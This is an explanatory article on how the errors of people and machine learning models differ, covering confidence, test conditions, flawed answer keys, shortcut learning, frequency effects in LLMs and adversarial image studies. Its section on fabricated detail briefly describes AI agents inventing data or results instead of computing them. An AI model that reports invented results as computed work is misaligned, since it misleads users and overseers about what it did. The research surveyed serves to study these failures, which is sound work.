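# How the errors of people and machine learning models differ

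## What error distributions are and why people compare them

An error distribution describes how a system's errors are spread across sizes, kinds, items and levels of confidence, rather than how many it makes. The system can be a person, a group of people or a machine learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Much of the recent interest concerns large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text and then tune to answer requests.

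Counting errors requires a set of items, such as questions, images or medical scans, and an answer key that lists the answers that count as correct. An error is an answer that disagrees with the key. The error rate is the share of items answered wrongly, and accuracy is the share answered correctly. The error distribution describes each error by which item it occurred on, what kind of mistake it was, how far the answer was from the one in the key, and how confident the person or model was. Statisticians often use the term more narrowly, for the spread of the numerical differences between the answers given and those in the key, but that definition leaves out most of what people argue about when they compare themselves with machines.

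Take a test of 100 items, each with a number for an answer, and two invented systems that both get 90 right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answers off by less than 10% | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong answers off by a factor of ten or more | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong answers with stated confidence of 90% or higher | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong answers among the 20 hardest items | 9 | 2 |

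Rechecking the 20 hardest items finds nine of A's mistakes but only two of B's, and rechecking 20 random items would find at least as many of B's. Rechecking every answer with a stated confidence under 90% finds nine of A's mistakes and one of B's. If the numbers are invoice amounts of similar size, one of B's large mistakes can cost more than all of A's. The rows can also vary separately. A third system could make small errors with high confidence, or huge ones only on hard items.

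*Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* argues that accuracy alone can give a false impression that two agents know or process things alike. People also compare errors for a practical reason, to see whether two agents would do better together. *ARFBench* (2026), a test of questions about time series from software incidents, included a small study with four researchers at the monitoring company Datadog, two of them experts in the domain. The study found that models and experts "largely have different error distributions", so *ARFBench* also reports a theoretical score for a model and an expert together, with a perfect judge who picks the right answer whenever either one has it. With such a judge, two systems with 90% accuracy would score 100% together if they never missed the same item, and 90% if they missed all the same items.

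### The claim that machine errors are of another sort

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay in IEEE Spectrum, begins with the safeguards that societies have built against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and surgical teams count their instruments. These safeguards work because human errors follow a familiar pattern. They occur at the edge of a person's knowledge, and they rise and fall with fatigue and distraction. They also cluster, so one calculus mistake makes others likely. People tend to admit ignorance in the areas where they make mistakes, so someone who gets calculus wrong will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know."

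They argue that LLM errors come at seemingly random times and are spread evenly over topics, so a model might be as likely to make a mistake in calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats. They also say the model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. They therefore propose training models to make more human-like mistakes and building new checks for the mistakes that remain.

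The essay describes the models of January 2025 and argues from examples, without measuring where errors fall. It also qualifies its argument by comparing LLMs' behaviour with people's. Small changes of wording can substantially change an LLM's answer, but survey researchers see the same effect in people. LLMs tend towards words that were common in their training data, which may resemble the human habit of going with whatever comes to mind first.

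People who hold this belief often also think that human mistakes are at least close to the right answer, while machine mistakes are absurd. Schneier and Sanders do not say this, and they expressly deny that the frequency or severity of mistakes sets AI apart. The impression comes largely from image recognition. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) collects the standard examples, such as a network that labels an overturned school bus a snowplow, or one that labels a daisy a jaguar after a slight change to the picture.

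Put together, the two beliefs contain at least seven statements that data could refute separately:

1. People's wrong answers lie closer to the right answer than models' wrong answers do, on a measure fixed in advance, such as numeric difference or number of edits.
2. Very large errors (the tail of the distribution) make up a bigger share of models' errors than of people's. This could hold even if typical errors were equally small on both sides. Whether the large errors also do more harm needs a measure of its own.
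3. People are less sure when they are wrong, and decline to answer more often when they do not know. Models state the same confidence either way.
4. People's errors fall mostly on hard items, and models' errors fall on easy and hard items alike.
5. A person who misses one item on a topic is likelier to miss the next one on it. For a model, one miss tells little about the next.
6. A model's misses coincide with those of people, or of other models, no more often than the error rates alone would produce. Schneier and Sanders do not draw this consequence, but it follows if the placement really is random; researchers test it with a statistic known as error consistency.
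7. A model's mistakes change from one asking to the next, so that pooling repeated answers removes them.

"Seemingly random" is ambiguous in a way that matters for several of these statements. A model's errors might be unpredictable to a person but still quite predictable from the model's own record on similar items. In that case the model's knowledge has a boundary too, but not where people expect it. Evidence that models fail on questions people find easy would support the fourth statement but would not settle the fifth.

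### What makes a comparison fair

Firestone borrows cognitive science's distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does under the conditions of a test). A baby who drops a toy may understand falling and lack only motor control. Two error distributions can likewise differ because of the test conditions, and many conditions can have this effect.

The human score in a comparison with models can vary widely depending on which people are tested. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, nine respondents answered 40 questions. Their scores ranged from 25% to 67.5%, with an average of 45%. Of 29 LLMs tested on the same questions, 21 beat the human average and seven beat the best respondent. But with so few questions, only six of the leads over the average were statistically significant, and none of the leads over the best respondent were.

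People's claims of expertise also don't reliably show how well they will do a task. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, online crowdworkers who declared expertise in English scored 68.5%, those who declared none scored 69.0%, and local student annotators scored 80.8%. The recruiting platform used the phrase "English language", and workers probably didn't realize that the researchers meant linguistics. Inattentive workers are a particular problem for research on error distributions because careless clicking produces errors unrelated to difficulty, which makes people look like the machines described in the essay.

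Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend adding attention checks and some items with obvious answers, and choosing novices or experts to suit the question. They also note that one claim of better-than-human image classification relied on a single human annotator. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) adds that there is no universal human to compare with, because psychology's participants and models' training text both come disproportionately from rich, educated, Western populations.

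Results for models vary at least as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, and in September 2026 OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and decides what it can carry over from earlier steps. With the better harness, the model scored 96.7% even with no reasoning effort, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. TNW also acknowledges that it compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% from the other harness. That older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tripled its score in July once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and compress long histories, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A list of the model's errors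 made before that change would have included many caused by forgetting.

The number of attempts also has to match. If a model is scored on the best of several tries and a person on only one, the retries remove errors from the model's results but not the person's. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses a more careful design. One of its analyses tries to tell human errors from LLM errors using 56 tasks that both groups did, and for people, its comparison of error categories includes only first attempts. The matched tasks yielded 144 human errors and 667 LLM errors, so any comparison of proportions has to account for the imbalance.

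Time limits turn errors into blanks. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research in Korean contexts, people had 30 minutes for each of 60 items and gave 9 right answers, 7 wrong ones and 44 non-answers. Counting blanks as zero gives a failure rate of 85%, while 44% of the answers people gave were wrong. A blank's distance from the truth can't be measured, so the 44 blanks drop out of any comparison of error sizes and mostly reflect the time limit.

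Tools can also make human errors harder to separate from model errors. For its human baseline, *AppSci-Bench* (2026) gave participants the same development environment as the AI agent and a soft limit of four hours, and also let them use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Such conditions may well be realistic, but they no longer isolate human error.

The instructions that people and models receive can also affect how their errors compare. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an example from grammar. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people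 or better. The amount of written-out reasoning a model is allowed can have a similar effect, since the same model may fail an item with a small allowance and solve it with a larger one.

A model can seem overconfident because of the format its answers must take. Older image classifiers had to pick from a fixed list of labels, so they called patches of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". They had no way to answer "none of these", whatever they had computed internally. Firestone describes an experiment in which he and a colleague, Zhou, showed people the same pictures and made them choose from labels on the same list. The people picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

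Some differences between people and models remain even when both are tested under the same conditions. Nine image networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same performed at or near chance, though people find the task trivial. Firestone considers the usual reasons to discount this gap and accepts it as real. Readers of such comparisons need at least the information that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to publish, which is human scores with their uncertainty and a list of every important difference between the human test and the AI test.

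### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the answer key. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, which is 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models broadly held, though this source is a vendor's blog post. The faulty problems would have done more harm to a study of which problems models miss than they did to the ranking.

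SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues, with hidden tests as the answer key that a model's fix must pass. Three developers reviewed each issue when OpenAI assembled the set in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), engineers re-examined 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of these problems. Some tests were too narrow. One imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Other tests were too broad and checked for repairs that nobody had asked for.

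The auditors picked problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%.

Answer keys can also hide errors. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its staff considered almost impossible, in one case helped by its knowledge of the software's later release notes. The company recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken too, some because their tests accept incomplete fixes. This problem predates LLMs. Researchers who rechecked ImageNet, a photo collection behind much of the progress in image recognition, found wrong labels and pictures with several objects but only one accepted answer,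 and relabelled them. Some work has no answer key. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that graders passed AI-written proofs with minor, fixable flaws, and that a few proofs were borderline.

As systems improve, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of their recorded errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 of 100 items. A system that answers 80% of the items correctly, with its mistakes spread evenly, will be marked wrong on about 24 items, 4 of which it answered correctly. A perfect system will be marked wrong on 5 items, even though it answered all of them correctly.

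These false errors closely resemble the pattern of errors people attribute to machines. The answerer was confident, with good reason, the item need not be hard, and the answer can be any distance from the recorded "truth" because that truth is itself a mistake. The remedy is to have someone recheck the items that a strong answerer missed with high confidence, and also a sample of the items it got right, since rechecking only the misses can never lower a score.

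## Kinds of error in people and in models, and what causes them

Psychologists sort human errors by where they arise on the way from an intention to an action. Donald Norman drew the main distinction, between slips and mistakes. In a slip, the plan is right but the action goes wrong, as when a driver sets off for the shops on a Saturday and takes the turning for the office. In a mistake, the action follows the plan but the plan is wrong, as when the driver goes to a shop thinking it is open when it isn't.

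James Reason expanded this into the Generic Error-Modelling System. *OntoPret* (2025), a formal vocabulary for machines that interpret human behaviour, outlines his system. Reason groups slips and lapses together as errors of practised skill. A slip is a wrongly executed step, and a lapse is a failure of memory, such as a forgotten step. Mistakes come from flawed planning or judgement, when a person applies a rule that doesn't fit or lacks the knowledge the case requires. Reason puts violations, such as shortcuts past a procedure, in a separate category because people commit them on purpose.

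The distinctions matter because different kinds of error have different causes and remedies. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026), which presents a scheme for classifying errors in videos of people following procedures, links steps done in the wrong order to mental load, time pressure, fatigue and divided attention. A checklist can help with such errors, but it doesn't help someone whose plan is wrong, because they can complete every step without noticing the problem. *From Explanation to Diagnosis* (2026) describes an AI video coach for students that makes the same distinction in its feedback. The coach gives a specific fix for a slip in notation and leaves the plan alone, but if a student lacks a concept, it explains the concept.

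Sorting an error this way requires knowing what the person was trying to do, which is seldom clear from a wrong answer alone. With people, an observer can ask what they were trying to do, or see whether they correct themselves as soon as they look again.

### Faulty procedures in arithmetic

A mistake can be perfectly regular. John Seely Brown and Kurt VanLehn, who studied children's subtraction around 1980, found that many wrong answers came from a consistent procedure with a fault in it. One common fault is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A pupil who does this with 403 − 128 works as follows:

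- Units: 8 − 3 = 5
- Tens: 2 − 0 = 2
- Hundreds: 4 − 1 = 3

The pupil writes 325, and the right answer is 275. The arithmetic within each column is correct, so the error isn't due to carelessness. The same pupil correctly solves 56 − 23, which requires no borrowing, but gets nearly every problem with borrowing wrong. Once the teacher has spotted the rule the pupil is following, they can predict each digit of the next wrong answer. Brown and VanLehn explained such errors as repairs. When a pupil reaches a step that their half-learned procedure doesn't cover, such as borrowing from a zero, they improvise a simple step that lets them continue.

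Errors that look random to an outsider can follow from a rule the person answering is using. Adults' errors on abstract grid puzzles are often regular in a similar way, according to *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. Whether LLMs follow stable faulty procedures of their own is a separate question from whether they can imitate a pupil's. *Error as a Lens* (Yang and Li, 2026) found that models had substantially more difficulty producing a wrong answer that shows a specified misconception than producing any wrong answer.

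### Cues that stop working

Much of the work on the causes of model error concerns shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. Standard tests usually draw their items from the same source as the training data, so any cue that predicted the answer in training also predicts it in the test, even if it has nothing to do with what the answer means.

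In one simple experiment, researchers trained a standard neural network (a model made of layers of simple numerical units) to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location rather than shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so nothing in them could have shown that shape was the intended one.

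The same thing happens with real data. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass but fail to recognize a cow on a beach. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to base its predictions partly on each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

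Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. One is a dataset in which the cue and the answer occur together. The other is training that rewards a model only for telling categories apart, which it can do without representing what a typical cat looks like. For example, standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

Shortcut errors cluster on the items where the cue doesn't match the truth. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around learned models, illustrates this with an obstacle detector for driverless trains that is right 99.99% of the time on average but consistently misses wheelchair users. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an average error rate is a poor guide to where the next error will occur. Schneier and Sanders's essay describes nearly the opposite pattern, in which errors are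 spread evenly over topics, though the two can look alike to someone who doesn't know the cue.

Animals and people also succeed at tests in ways the tester did not intend. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be using subtle differences of colour, which rats can barely see. Similarly, a student who learns a chapter by rote can do better on a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who understands the material. But people depend less on context than networks do when they recognize objects. They respond faster when an object appears in its usual setting, but their accuracy falls much less than a network's when that setting is missing.

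These examples predate reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long chains of steps before they answer. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets don't remove the opportunity for shortcuts, which is a reason to expect some to persist. In a recent case, GPT-5.2 succeeded at a software task in an unintended way, by using release notes it remembered. Remembering an answer differs somewhat from relying on a misleading cue, but both inflate a score in the same way. To find out how much a current model depends on a cue, researchers have to remove the cue and test again, because a high score on the familiar version doesn't measure that dependence.

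### The pull of frequent text

LLMs make some errors because they are trained mainly to predict the next word of text from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, predicted that a model will be more accurate when the right answer is common text than when it is rare. They expected this even in tasks such as counting, where only one answer is right and its frequency should not matter.

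Their argument starts from Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence for an answer with how likely the answer was to begin with:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

For an LLM, the last term reflects how common the answer is in text. Suppose a model has to count a list of 29 words. To use invented numbers, its processing of the list favours 29 over 30 by two to one, but 30 is three times as common in text. The product is then 2 × 1 for 29 and 1 × 3 for 30, so the model answers 30. If the processing favoured 29 by a thousand to one, the model would answer 29 even though 30 is more common. The effect should therefore be strongest where the model's processing is least reliable.

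McCoy and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 translated sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with 42% accuracy and into a rare version with 23%. The researchers used plain prompts and knew that better ones would raise the scores. They claimed only that some items are harder than others for these models, not that the models couldn't do the harder ones.

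The follow-up *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) ran part of the same set on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. The model did much better overall but showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

Many of o1-preview's scores were so close to 100% that they left little room for an effect of task frequency, which at first seemed to have disappeared. The researchers therefore made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into the rarer reverse order. When the messages in the cipher task were less likely, it did better on the common version of the cipher, which shifts letters by 13 places, than on one that shifts them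 by 12. Even where accuracy hardly differed, the amount of reasoning sometimes did. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% on the common task and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens, the units of text a model processes, on the rare one.

o1-preview is two years old, and its scores can't show how large the effect is in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The follow-up does suggest where to look, which is on items hard enough to produce errors and in the length of the reasoning. McCoy and colleagues also suggest a remedy, which is to hand such steps to ordinary program code that doesn't work by probability. A model that counts words by running a short program has no reason to prefer 30 to 29.

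People also err towards what they expect. Proofreaders miss a repeated "the", and most people have misread an unusual name as a familiar one. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating LLMs as a distinct type of system, and they designed their tests around the training task for that reason. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for more overlap. It compared people with 42 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on everyday reasoning questions. For each standard deviation increase in a model's preference for the right answer, human accuracy was about five percentage points higher. Adding two measures of how common the wording was barely changed that figure, so the overlap isn't simply a shared preference for familiar phrases. But this is a correlation across questions, and a question can be hard for people and for a model for different reasons.

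### Fabricated detail

LLMs sometimes produce a reference, a quotation or a measurement that doesn't exist, partly because of how they generate text. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, the software draws one word from that distribution, and the process repeats. If a user asks for the birthday of a little-known person, the model may have learned from its training text that the answer should be a month, a day and a year, even if the date itself appeared too rarely to be learned. The software then draws some date, which looks just like one the model had learned. The model produces "I don't know" only if training has made those words likely enough at that point, and scoring that rewards guessing makes them less likely.

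Fabrication differs from the pull of frequent text in the information available to the model. The prompt in the counting example contains everything needed for the right answer, but the birthday isn't in the prompt, so a model that hasn't learned it can't recover it by processing the prompt more carefully.

People also fill gaps in their memory with plausible details that they sincerely believe. Psychologists call the clinical form confabulation. Students who bluff in an exam also invent details, but they know they are doing it. The two cases look the same on paper but would need different treatment, since only the bluffer can stop on request. The equivalent question for a model is whether its internal state distinguishes a learned date from an invented one, which we can't tell from the invented date alone.

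Research on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, shows that the problem persists in 2026. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) drew its types of error from records of real runs instead of fixing them in advance. It merged several similar types, including unsupported claims and unsupported final conclusions, into one called "Unsupported Commitment". This category is wider than fabrication, because an unsupported claim can still be true. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses a narrower category for cases in which an agent invents data or results instead of computing them.

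### Altered images as a test of cause

Researchers can compare the causes of human and network errors unusually directly by making small changes to a picture to mislead a network, then showing the changed picture to people. If the changes also push people towards the network's wrong answer, people and the network must be sensitive to some of the same features. If people are unaffected, the network's error depends on something that human vision ignores or gives less weight than other features.

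Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues brought the effect to wide attention in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could mislead a second network trained on different data. For some years researchers largely assumed that such changes would not mislead people, though few had checked.

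In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether alterations that mislead networks also influence people. They showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and had them choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. Some pictures carried an alteration that pushed networks towards the wrong answer. Others carried the same alteration upside down, which kept its strength but broke its relation to the picture, so a general loss of quality couldn't explain a difference between the two. In a further condition, both answers were wrong. For example, the researchers altered a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and looked at whether people chose "dog" over "cat". They concluded that the alterations influenced people who had so little time to look.

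In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an effect size of 0.66 standard deviations for an experiment with the same design and number of people. Error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the alteration than with the upside-down control (95% confidence interval). The gap was smaller when another 50 people sorted cats from dogs with no time limit, with 13.5% errors for the alteration and 8.9% for the control. The researchers acknowledge that some of the effect may come from alterations that obscure useful parts of the picture.

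*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments, without a time limit, on patterns and television static that networks had labelled as familiar objects. In the first, 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one for each of 48 pictures. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants chose it more often than chance. In a later experiment with 48 labels on screen, about 90% of people again picked the network's label more often than chance.

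In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and objected to that last way of counting. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a person guessing at random would get one match on average, so someone with two matches and 46 disagreements counts as agreeing with the network. By this measure, even blindfolded participants would have shown 45% agreement. In the experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on at least half of the pictures.

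Dujmović and colleagues then changed the labels people could choose from. One picture showed a bright orange curve that the network labelled a volcano. When the other options were random, people could pick "volcano" by elimination. When the options were a lighter, a missile, a table lamp and a volcano, all of which can include a bright orange curve, people's agreement with the network fell almost to chance. The network had more than 99% confidence in its label with all 1,000 categories available.

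The results depend heavily on what people had to choose between:

| Experiment | Options | Choices that matched the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone | Network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone | Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone | 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Dujmović and colleagues | Four labels, alternatives random | 50% | 25% |
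| Dujmović and colleagues | Four labels that share a visible feature | 28.5% | 25% |

Dujmović and colleagues have the better explanation for most of this agreement. People noticed a colour or a curve, ruled out the labels that didn't fit and guessed among the rest. A few pictures did look like the object, such as one that the network labelled as a chain-link fence.

Guessing by elimination can't explain the results of the main experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, because each person compared two nearly identical versions of one photograph. They had as much time as they liked to choose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In some trials the photograph showed neither a cat nor anything like one. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, and in all three they chose the version that the networks' responses predicted more often than chance, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage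 points. This happened even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

The smallest alterations affected people much less than they affected a network. In the experiment that used two different wrong categories, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials with these alterations, while a network that hadn't been involved in producing the pictures made it on 85.3%. Chance was 50%, so people were 2 points above it and the network was about 35 points above it. People also made few errors when the researchers asked them directly what an altered picture showed. So the experiments showed that people and networks share a sensitivity to the alterations, but not that people make the network's error under ordinary conditions.

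Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to fine statistical patterns in natural images that affect both people and networks. Similar structure in networks and the brain is a less likely cause, since two quite different network designs both predicted people's choices. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) supports the idea that the alterations carry real information, because averaging alterations from several networks revealed recognizable shapes, including a frog. Veerabadran and colleagues list several possible reasons why the alterations affect networks much more than people, including poorer training data, training for classification alone, little explicit representation of depth and separate objects, and a lack of the feedback connections common in the visual cortex.

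Even image classifiers trained to resist such alterations remain vulnerable to them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for seventeen of these hardened classifiers. One identified 75.0% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 53.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of tests with misleading alterations. Another fell from 75.3% to 38.8%. Hardening also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the newest hardened models have come closer to standard ones but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that vulnerability to small alterations is widespread in convolutional networks, the type that long dominated image recognition. These findings concern image classifiers, and the figures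 don't carry over to reasoning models that accept pictures.

### One typology for every agent

If people and models share some sensitivities and some kinds of failure, one vocabulary might describe the errors of both. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, explores a typology that would apply to any artificial or biological agent in any domain. The paper argues for it by pointing to what coarser measures leave out. Error consistency, for example, measures whether two systems tend to miss the same items, but not whether they miss them for the same reasons. Finer categories might show how each system reached its answer and how to reduce its errors.

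With a common vocabulary, researchers could describe and count the same kinds of error in people and models. Several schemes already borrow from psychology. *Agents' Last Exam* sorts failures into problems of understanding, approach and execution, plus faults in the surrounding infrastructure. It attributes an error to missing expertise if a domain expert would have avoided it. *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (2025) adapts Reason's levels for AI, on the grounds that AI systems needn't mirror human cognition.

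Diagnosis is harder, and researchers who label model errors tend to be careful about it. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), which presents a system for testing agents on reasoning tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Sol labelled a sample of incorrect attempts and found a visible reasoning error in 83.2% of them. The paper describes its error families as "not root-cause attributions". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "cognitive errors" for observable flaws in what an agent does, and says the term does not imply a human-like mental state.

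*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021), an older proposal, shows what a typology for diagnosis could look like. It presents a statistical model that infers the source of errors from the behaviour of a person, a robot or a simulated agent. The model separates blind spots, where the agent's representation of a situation leaves out something it needs, from other errors, such as noise in carrying out an action. An agent with a blind spot needs better perception, while training or support for attention can reduce the other errors. Researchers can therefore test a diagnosis by checking whether the matching repair helps. The categories in the ICML proposal would need to pass the same kind of test before they counted as explanations. That proposal acknowledges that comparing errors gives only a partial picture and recommends looking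 at an agent's behaviour more broadly.

Calling an error a "slip" can mislead, because slips in people and in LLMs can have different causes. When a person writes the wrong digit in a sum they know how to do, the likely causes are fatigue and distraction, and a rest may help. When an LLM writes the wrong digit, the cause may be an unlucky draw from its distribution over next words. A model that starts each question in a fresh session carries over no fatigue, so a rest won't help, but asking again may. Anthropic compares such inconsistent failures to people being "a hot mess", but a similar pattern of errors doesn't establish a common cause.

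Suppose a pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column answers 325 to 403 − 128, and a model gives the same answer. If the model usually answers 275, the correct result, when asked again, its error was closer to a slip. If it keeps answering 325, it can be tested on 612 − 358, for which the pupil's rule gives 346 instead of 254. A model that answers 346, and makes the matching error on further problems, probably follows the same rule. A model that goes wrong mainly when the correct result is a rare number is more likely to be favouring text that was common in its training data.

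Even if a pupil and a model follow the same wrong rule in subtraction, the causes could differ. The pupil may have half-learned the procedure and made up a step to replace the one they didn't know, while the model may have learned from text that contained other pupils' wrong answers. A lesson on borrowing might then correct the pupil's errors but not the model's.

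## How far wrong answers lie from the right one

A wrong answer can be close to the right one on one measure and far from it on another. If the right answer is 833, then 633 is 200 too low but has only one wrong digit, while 829 is only 4 too low but has two. For numbers, researchers mostly use either the numeric difference, often as a share of the right answer, or the edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer.

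| Wrong answer | Numeric difference from 833 | Share of 833 | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 834 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 829 | 4 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 823 | 10 | 1.2% | 1 |
| 800 | 33 | 4% | 2 |
| 633 | 200 | 24% | 1 |
| 8,330 | 7,497 | 900% | 1 |

A stray zero at the end is a smaller error than rounding to 800 when measured by edit distance. That measure is useful for finding a typing error in an account number, but not for ordering chairs for a hall, where the numerical difference matters more. The same data can therefore support or contradict the belief that people's wrong answers lie closer to the truth than models', depending on which measure the researcher picks.

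### Estimating quantities

When people judge how many dots flashed on a screen, or how heavy a parcel is, their answers scatter around the true value, and the scatter grows roughly in proportion to that value. This is an instance of Weber's law, named after the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, who found that the smallest difference people notice between two weights is roughly a constant fraction of the weight. For example, if someone can only just tell 100 grams from 110, they can only just tell 1,000 grams from 1,100.

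One explanation is that the mind represents quantities on a compressed scale, like a scale of logarithms, on which the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 100 to 200. Random noise of a fixed size on that scale multiplies or divides the estimate by some factor instead of adding a fixed amount. Eriksson and Lindskog (2017), in *Encoding of Numerical Information in Memory*, write the model as

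log X′ = log X + e, which is the same as X′ = X × exp(e)

where X is the true number, X′ is the person's answer and e is noise drawn from a normal distribution with an average of zero. If the standard deviation of e is 0.2, about two thirds of estimates of 100 fall between 82 and 122, and about two thirds of estimates of 1,000 fall between 819 and 1,221. Another explanation keeps the scale even and has the noise grow with the quantity. Both predict errors of a roughly constant percentage.

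People probably have this kind of error in mind when they think of human mistakes as near misses. Small errors are common and larger ones are steadily rarer. With the noise in this example, an answer ten times too large would almost never occur. But Weber's law describes quantities that people perceive. It doesn't limit how wrong people can be when they guess unfamiliar facts, such as another country's national debt, or explain why research teams can get different estimates from the same data.

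### Adding numbers

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva found a very different pattern in Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They gave it 5,000 additions of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, and most of its wrong totals were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across additions of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors had just one wrong digit, which often wasn't the units digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which makes 833, they describe answers such as 633 or 823 as more likely than 831 or 834. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern when it added twenty numbers.

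If the model computed an approximate total and noise shifted it slightly, wrong answers would cluster closely around 833, and 834 would be more common than 823. A single wrong digit, however, can produce either a tiny error or a very large one, because it changes the total by at most 9 in the units place and by at least 100 in the hundreds place.

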